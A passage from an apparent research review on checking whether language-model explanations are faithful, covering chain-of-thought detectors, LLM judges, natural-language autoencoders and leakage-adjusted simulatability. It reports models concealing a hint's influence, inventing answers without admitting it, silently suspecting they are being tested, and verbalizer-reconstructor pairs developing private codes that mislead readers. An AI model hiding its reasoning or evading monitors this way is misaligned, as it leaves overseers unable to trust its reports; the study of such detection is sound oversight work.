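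The researchers then tested three kinds of detector. Counterfactual methods alter the chain or the question, for example by inserting a mistake or cutting the chain short, and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does not, the written steps may not have affected the answer. Logit-based methods use the model's token probabilities, for example to check whether its confidence in the answer grows over the chain. Language-model judges read the text and either assess the whole chain or look for errors in individual steps.

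The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four sets of questions. The logit-based methods need token probabilities that were not available for the two commercial models.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole chain | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| Judge, step by step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Inserting a mistake | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
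| Cutting the chain short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Confidence in the answer | 51 | 43 | – | – |
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |

The whole-chain judge had the highest average score for every target model, though its lead was narrow for Gemini. On Gemini's chains for the biomedical questions, removing steps scored 67 and the judge scored 43.

Shen and colleagues conclude that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in stronger models because it is more convincing. But part of the drop in F1 occurs because annotators labelled fewer of the stronger models' chains as unfaithful, and F1 tends to fall when the cases to be found are rare, as the scores for random guessing show. Kappa, which corrects for chance, varies less consistently with model strength. On the logic questions, the whole-chain judge's agreement with the annotators was lowest for Gemini (0.30) but highest for GPT-4o mini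 (0.59).

A more serious problem is that the labels record how sound the reasoning looks. The two annotators read the question, the chain and the answer, and their instructions described much the same signs of unfaithfulness as the judge's prompt. A high F1 score therefore means that the judge applies written criteria much as the annotators do. The counterfactual and logit-based methods measure the target model, and they score lower whenever those measurements conflict with the annotators' impressions.

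One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model noted that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for anything and chose the correct answer. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful, saying that it overturned earlier reasoning without an explanation. Such a reversal is hard to find in the text, which also doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. In another case, the reason the annotators gave was that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

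The most common sign of unfaithfulness in the dataset was a skipped step. But if the model itself skipped that step, a chain that leaves it out is an accurate account of bad reasoning. The annotators labelled 52% of chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of chains with correct answers. Models may really be less faithful when they are wrong, or the annotators may have looked harder for faults once they noticed a mistake.

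None of this shows that the counterfactual methods are better. A model may correct an inserted mistake and so reach the same answer. These methods also test whether the written steps helped cause the answer, not whether they describe the reasoning correctly. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the visible signs match the model's internal reasoning.

### Ratings of conventional explanations

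Language model judges can also rate explanations that no language model wrote. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by 38 people with 38 sets of ratings from GPT-4o and 38 from a smaller Mistral model. The target model was a small neural network that used four measurements to classify iris flowers as one of two species.

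For each of six flowers, the raters saw three versions of the task. One had an explanation from LIME, a method that gives each measurement a weight. Another showed similar flowers from the training data, and the third had no explanation. The raters predicted the species and then scored the explanation from 1 to 5 on how well they understood it, how satisfying, complete and useful they found it, and how much they trusted it.

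People and both language models gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation. For the two real explanations, the models' scores for understanding did not differ significantly from people's, but on each of the other four statements, at least one model differed from people. GPT-4o rated the two explanations significantly differently on all five statements, while people did so on none.

GPT-4o's ratings were also far more uniform than people's. The study's F statistic compares the variation between types of explanation with the variation among ratings of the same type. For understanding, it was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. On a five-point scale, a value that high means GPT-4o gave each type of explanation almost the same score every time, so 38 samples from one model cannot represent the range of opinion among 38 people.

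The experiment measured perceived quality. It could not test whether a judge would detect an unfaithful explanation, because Wang and colleagues chose flowers for which both explanations pointed to the correct species, which left no misleading explanation to detect. They conclude that language models can assist human raters but not yet replace them.

### Judging whether an explanation admits a known influence

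A hint planted in the prompt can provide the evidence about the target model that a judge otherwise lacks. Once the evaluator knows that the hint changed the model's answer, the judge only has to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers insert a thought into a model's private reasoning that leads the model to leave a usual item out of a list. They then ask the model why the item is missing. The judge receives the inserted thought and the explanation, and decides whether the model disclosed the influence, made up another reason or evaded the question.

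Judges make mistakes even on this limited task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model judged whether chains of thought acknowledged a hint. It agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases and often missed real acknowledgements. The paper repeats some of its tests using only chains that do not mention the hint at all, and the overall trends stay the same. It also argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a correct verdict of "not acknowledged" may not prove that the chain is unfaithful.

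Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how far the results depend on who or what does the classifying. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then used three methods to decide whether the chains acknowledged the hint:

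- A program searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
- The same program ran first, and three language models then voted on the cases it had not matched. This raised the figure to 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case, with instructions to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It found acknowledgements in 69.7% of cases.

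The table compares the second method with Sonnet for each kind of hint.

| Hint | Patterns and vote | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Improperly obtained answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For hints about someone's opinion, only the patterns and vote found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. Agreement between the two methods was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the patterns and vote but seventh according to Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

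Many disagreements involved chains like one that says a professor prefers answer B and then adds that careful analysis also leads to B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not because the chain presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting a range of results from several classifiers.

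The stricter reading seems better for measuring faithfulness in this example. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is misleading. But Sonnet can also be too lenient. It counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of a hint in the metadata. The study has no human labels to show which method was right more often.

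Young's data come closer to measuring faithfulness than the labels in FaithCoT-Bench because runs of the target model show that the answer changed. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, since each model answered each version of a question only once. The three methods also tested only whether a chain of thought reports one influence, and a chain that does could still misdescribe the rest of the decision.

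### Planted errors and missing steps

Mittal and Arike tested whether judges could tell if a chain of reasoning was valid and complete, which can be settled from the text. They started with 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. They had a language model rewrite one middle step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous steps. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". They also created 1,800 incomplete solutions by deleting 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps.

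In the first test, a judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one. In the third, it rated incomplete solutions from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning they contained. The researchers also ran the first two tests on unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

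| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Correct steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Altered step identified exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Average rating with 70% of middle steps deleted | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

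The judges noticed errors much more often than they located them. When they got the position wrong, they tended to choose a step that was too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious. o4-mini detected errors more easily in steps with many mathematical symbols than in ordinary prose, so judges may miss more errors in explanations written entirely in prose.

The false alarms on whole solutions make these judges less useful in practice. If 20 out of 100 solutions contained an error, a judge with o4-mini's rates would flag about 19 of those 20 and about 32 of the 80 sound ones, so only about 19 of its 51 warnings would be correct.

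All three judges overrated incomplete solutions. With 70% of the middle steps removed, the reference rating averaged 2.17, well below the judges' averages. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which also saw the original solution and the deleted steps. Because a model produced them, they are less reliable than the labels for planted errors, where the researchers knew which step they had changed. A capable judge may fill in missing steps without noticing, because the remaining text still reads smoothly.

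These labels show whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it is faithful in the sense of matching a model's real reasons. Mittal and Arike say that their notion of faithfulness, unlike that of Shen and colleagues, concerns the structure of the reasoning. A second model wrote the faulty step in each altered solution, so the solution is no longer any model's account of its own reasoning. The results still set a limit on more ambitious uses of judges. A judge that cannot reliably find a faulty step when the text contains everything it needs has little chance of inferring causes that the text leaves out.

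### Exact answers from a model checker

In some artificial settings, researchers can calculate the correct answers to questions that an explanation depends on. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models that explain the actions of another system, such as a program that has learned to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. A model checker, rather than another language model, grades the explainers. This program examines every possible state of the environment and computes exact probabilities.

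Suppose that moving right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the program to one of two neighbouring squares, with probability 0.1 each. If the chance of eventually reaching the goal is 0.9 from the intended square, 0.5 from one neighbour and 0 from the other, which is a hole, then the value of moving right is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.77$$

The model checker can calculate this value for every move and so test an explainer's claim that moving right was the best choice. Gross and Spieker asked about the best and worst actions, the probability of success, dead ends and similar facts in seven environments. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, compared with 51% for random answers. Gemma 3 1B passed only 43%, but the researchers had chosen difficult cases, and on randomly chosen cases it did about as well as random answers.

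The grades are exact, but they concern facts about the environment. Gross and Spieker do not treat a passing grade as proof of faithfulness, but they argue that an explainer must get such facts right before it can explain any program's actions faithfully. This requirement may be too strong. If a program has learned to move right on every square, "it always moves right" is a faithful explanation, and an explainer can give it without knowing which move is best.

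An explainer could also state every fact correctly and still give the wrong reason for an action. For example, moving right may be the best action on a particular square, but the program may move right there only because it does so everywhere. The researchers note that a model checker can analyse a particular program's behaviour in the same way as it analyses the best possible behaviour. This would allow exact tests of claims about what the program does in other states, but not of claims about its internal computation.

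## Checking a description of a single activation

An evaluator learns little about a model's internal state by predicting its answers or checking facts about its environment. Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe that state in English, one activation at a time. As a built-in test, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The test needs no human labels and scores every description, but researchers disagree about whether a good score means the description is true.

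### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then reproduces the input from the code. Here the input is an activation, the code is a short English text, and the network consists of two retrained copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes those passages as input and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

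The verbalizer produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers began with a "warm start". They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would use to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the guesses.

In the main phase of training, the two models no longer have guesses to copy. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that bring the reconstructor closest to the original activation. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from its errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The aim is to minimise the reconstruction loss:

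$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and the expression being averaged is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The researchers scale all activations to a length of 1. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of a method that always outputs the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

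$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and outputting it for either activation gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for the first activation and (0, 1) for the second, its squared errors are 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.6. The first reconstruction was poor and the second was perfect, so the FVE for a whole set does not measure how well any one description worked.

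The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The fully trained autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### From good reconstruction to a true description

The argument for trusting the score is that the reconstructor never sees the original activation, so it can do better than the average only if the description contains information about that activation. Descriptions are also short, so a false or irrelevant claim takes up space that a useful one could fill. Training for better reconstruction should therefore push the verbalizer to report what the activation contains.

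Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this. They ran five tests on cases where they could anticipate what an activation would contain, and scores rose during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presents the more informative descriptions as more important than the better reconstruction.

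The researchers warn that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The verbalizer could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The verbalizer could also copy out the target model's input, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from that. The researchers saw some copying, but the limit of about 500 tokens prevents the verbalizer from reproducing a long text in full.

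Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French tested whether they contained a private code. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. But these tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false claim is still false when paraphrased, and the reconstructor may be able to use it just as well.

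Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a description. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If $V$ is the original verbalizer, $R$ the original reconstructor and $\sigma$ the swap, the new pair computes

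$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

where the symbol ∘ means that the step on its right comes first. The two swaps cancel out, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same. A person who reads the new descriptions, however, will think that a model planning to write "rabbit" is planning to write "mouse".

The same proof works for any consistent relabelling, but it does not show that training produces autoencoders of this kind. The warm start and the penalty on changes in style favour ordinary English. Denamganaï adds that better reconstruction may still correlate with more useful descriptions among the autoencoders researchers actually train, though this has to be tested empirically.

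### Checks on single claims

The most direct check is to compare a description with the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one against the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

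Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a well-known chronicle that the text did not mention. The model may have associated the text with this chronicle, but a judge that reads only the text has to mark the claim false even if it did. The check also covers only claims about the text, whereas auditors mostly want to know about the model's plans and beliefs.

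In a second check, the evaluator deletes one claim from the description and measures how much the reconstructor's error rises. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

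Šekrst and Geld offer a different reading of these results, in which the reconstructor seems to reward claims for being close to the right topic, and true claims do best because they are usually the closest. If it responded to truth, they argue, it would treat related and unrelated false claims alike. Their reading also fits the constant rate of false claims, which should have fallen if the training signal favoured truth.

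Repetition is a third sign of reliability. The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description had appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions, so its habitual mistakes could recur too. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur.

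### Steering the model with an edited description

An evaluator can also test a description by changing the target model's activation and observing what it does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the rabbit. They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target model's real activation:

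$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited description}) - R(\text{original description})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

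Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead, and applied the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than for a random change. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and seemed not to occur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

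Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that it might have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The intervention would have the same effect in all three cases. The evidence in both experiments comes from changes in the model's behaviour, and a high reconstruction score would not have provided it.

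The same difficulty affects the most prominent use of these tools, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's use of its coding tool, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from thoughts of testing changed the rate in the expected direction.

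These results show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld note that it might not be a belief about being tested, because a state that responds to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way.

### High scores with implausible statements

If good reconstruction required true statements, an autoencoder that started with false ones would have to correct them to reconstruct as well as a normal one. Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had Claude write false statements related to each text and used them for one autoencoder's warm start. They then trained this autoencoder and a normal one in the same way, and had a judge rate how well the claims in their descriptions fitted the text.

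| | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder's reconstruction eventually became almost as good as the normal one's, while 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. The normal autoencoder's statements became less plausible as its reconstruction improved, although the argument for the score implies that they should become more plausible.

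The false statements may have carried more information than these figures suggest. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when instructed to make everything false, and the passage about the final token matters most for reconstruction. The false statements also tended to stay near the right topic. A reconstructor could therefore have used a few correct fragments and a rough theme. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far more accurate claims. Even so, two autoencoders with almost equal scores differed about tenfold in how often their statements were plausible.

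Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims in a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model. The method resembles the deletion test, but a language model replaces each specific claim with a false alternative, such as a different name or place, and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto rescales the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations so that 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect, and then calculates

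$$\text{grounding} = \text{score of the description} - \text{score with one claim changed}$$

If changing a claim lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim's grounding is 0.01. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if the drop is more than 0.05.

The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, yet only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. These figures are lower bounds because the method is not very sensitive. In one control, the activation was known to contain a topic, and the method detected it only 28% of the time. But even if the method missed three-quarters of the grounded claims at the original threshold, the true share would be below 10%.

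The audit shows that the autoencoder could have replaced nearly any single detail with a false one and scored almost as well. It does not show that the other 98% of claims were false, since a claim can be true and still make no difference to the reconstructor.

Such audits depend on careful edits. When Dingeto used a different language model to make the edits, the model often also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

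Dingeto also changed whole descriptions to find out what the score depends on.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor works from the gist of the description. The table alone cannot establish this, because masking the content words removes both the gist and the details, but it makes a good case when combined with the finding that single details hardly matter. A further test suggests that many details were missing from the activation itself. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, was about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. The verbalizer may therefore be making up details that it cannot get from the activation.

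### Private codes

To find out whether false claims can help a reconstructor, Dingeto built small models that read artificial stories with known contents. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The activation came from a point before the story mentioned that she would juggle and find a bead. In the autoencoder's description, Mia was at a market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. This description scored 0.94, and the table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each word.

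| Word in the description | Correct word | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. "Paint" mattered most, even though the activation could not have contained the activity, because the model had not yet processed that part of the story. Some words had taken on a meaning specific to the verbalizer and reconstructor, and Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training.

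A second reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output can expose private codes. When it replaced the original reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the descriptions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims that had been grounded remained grounded. The paraphrasing test would be less likely to detect such a code, because changing "market" to "bazaar" preserves the private meaning if the two words are close enough for the reconstructor.

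Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. The codes then disappeared in the artificial stories. The remedy requires control over the target model's training and protects only the chosen facts.

Codes also occur outside artificial settings. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor in released autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The new reconstructor did no worse than the original with Qwen's descriptions but did worse with some of Gemma's, which suggests that the describer and reconstructor in Gemma's autoencoder had learned conventions of their own.

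### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description in ordinary English can allow an activation to be reconstructed accurately without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts: a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction. Changing the activation itself could distinguish between the claims about softening bad news and estimating social class, because they predict different effects on the output.

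The example is idealised, since words about a state's purpose will often affect the reconstruction too, as in the experiment with rewards and penalties. Šekrst and Geld reply that in such cases the score depends on how much the words change the reconstruction, not on whether they are true.

Denamganaï measured a related gap with about 95 real conversations for each of the two models. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, then edited it into eight false versions, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". A judge read the autoencoder's description and picked the account that fitted best. The basic score is the share of false versions that rank below the true one, counting ties as half. The judge can sometimes identify the true account without useful evidence, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge a description from the wrong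 conversation. The gain is the improvement over this floor divided by the largest possible improvement, like the normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues used.

With a floor of 0.60, a score of 0.65 would be a gain of 0.05 out of a possible 0.40, or about 12%. The judge's gain was about 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the judge read the conversation itself, its gain was between 92% and 100%. In an easier version of the test, where the false accounts came from other conversations, gains for Qwen were between 58% and 74%. The descriptions therefore helped the judge identify the conversation but did little to help it separate true details from false ones.

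Activation oracles, which learn from questions with known answers, gave the judge a gain of 19%, which did not close the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording the question raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by up to 10%.

Auditors can treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld consider this sound advice but think it fails where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record of whether a deployed model is hiding a goal or believes it is being tested. They propose that tools report claims that identify a state separately from claims about what the state does. Auditors would then test a sample of the second kind by changing the activation, and treat the rest as unverified. Such tests could refute some false claims, but more than one account of a state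 may fit the results, as the dispute over beliefs shows.

### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) judged descriptions by whether they help with tasks that resemble an audit, rather than by reconstruction. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3 8B and chose tasks for which they knew the answer or could find it by running the model.

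The first set of tasks concerned latent knowledge, meaning information that a model picks up but does not report when asked. The texts were blog posts, book excerpts and English essays, and Qwen had to state the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. It received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

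This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can contain useful information about a model's internal state. But a verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it may draw inferences that go beyond the activation, so some of the improvement could come from its guesses. The advantage may also disappear with a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

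The second task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. The researchers ran the last question with and without the square. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer both times. Each group had 438 cases. A judge then read a description of the activation at the final square and had to decide which group the case belonged to.

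Scores on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the autoencoder helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, citing the fact that activation tools have failed to improve predictions about real conversations. Denamganaï's results suggest instead that the verbalizer leaves out information the activations contain, at least in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. In a similar test on those models, a probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

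In the third task, on fabrication, Qwen had to look up a fact, a citation or a status in 62 scenarios where the information was unavailable. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. A judge then checked the descriptions for signs that Qwen's activations encoded the fabrication, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm on about 1% of descriptions of honest answers. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this task to compare autoencoders.

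### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original text and several possible continuations, and gave each description an accuracy rating $s$ from 1 to 9. Training then used

$$\text{reward} = \text{reconstruction reward} + 0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

A description with the top rating gained 0.0213 in reward, and one with the lowest rating lost the same amount. These adjustments accounted for about half of the variation in reward between descriptions.

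The researchers trained the autoencoder for 500 ordinary rounds, then added a reward of this type for the last 50. Its checkable claims became substantially more accurate. It became somewhat worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but its other abilities hardly changed.

Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. One text announced an event run by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at "Loyola Chicago", which was specific but wrong. The autoencoder trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which was less likely to be wrong but also less informative. A verbalizer can thus improve its accuracy by making vaguer claims, and an evaluator who counts only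 false claims could mistake this for better descriptions.

### Abilities that decline as reconstruction improves

Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal and at reporting inserted concepts. But they got worse at identifying the period of a book excerpt, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

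Performance also declined on a test of hidden mathematical reasoning. Qwen had to answer problems without writing out any steps, and a judge checked whether a description of its activation mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular formula. These results are averages over 12 training runs with four versions of the autoencoder, so a single unlucky run can't account for them.

The researchers suggest that information useful to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, and that as training continues the verbalizer replaces it with something that helps the reconstructor more, possibly quotations from the text. In one variant, the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that read the last 12 tokens of the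 text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant's descriptions.

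## Scores that can be earned without the explanation

An explanation-free baseline is a method scored on the same test as the simulator, but without access to the explanation. One example is a reconstructor that is given twelve tokens of the original text instead of a description. When such a baseline does almost as well as a simulator with the explanation, the simulator's score is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. Researchers have found strong explanation-free baselines for tests of local explanations and of neuron descriptions. In other tests, the simulator uses the explanation, but only because the explanation reveals the answer.

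### Leakage

In the simplest simulation test, the simulator reads an input and an explanation of the target model's answer, then predicts that answer. The explanation "B, because B is the best choice" would allow a perfect prediction without giving any reason, a problem called leakage. Changing the input, as counterfactual tests do, reduces leakage but does not remove it, since an explanation can also contain the answer to the new question.

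In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction. Their target models answered common-sense questions with three choices, or judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. As the simulator, they trained T5-Base, a small language model, to predict the target models' answers. During training they sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so that the simulator learned to predict each answer from both together, from the input alone and from the explanation alone.

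An item counts as leaking if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone. The researchers calculate the gain from explanations separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then average the two results:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Each $G$ is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 0.25, while the other 20 lower it by 0.10. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.18. The adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.10) / 2, or 0.075. It is lower because the 20 explanations that reduced accuracy now get half the weight instead of a fifth.

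One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with "exhaustion" among the choices. The explanation, that such runners are "likely to be exhausted", leaked. Another question asked when people buy more products. The answer was "economic boom", but the explanation was only "being able to use", one of the wrong choices. This explanation did not leak, and it changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

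Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself, because a good explanation usually makes its conclusion clear. By their simulator's measure, about 85% of the human-written explanations for the common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for the sentence pairs. Adjusting for leakage can still change the assessment of a model. With one model's explanations, the simulator correctly predicted 93.7% of answers about sentence pairs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points.

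The leakage label is only approximate. With three choices, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right about a third of the time, and those items count as leaking. The label also misses some leaks. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items, they could recover the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

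### When nearly every explanation leaks

Giving both groups equal weight makes the adjusted score unstable when one group is tiny. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half of the score. Changing one prediction among those three moves the adjusted score by about 17 percentage points (1/2 × 1/3), but moves the raw gain by only one point.

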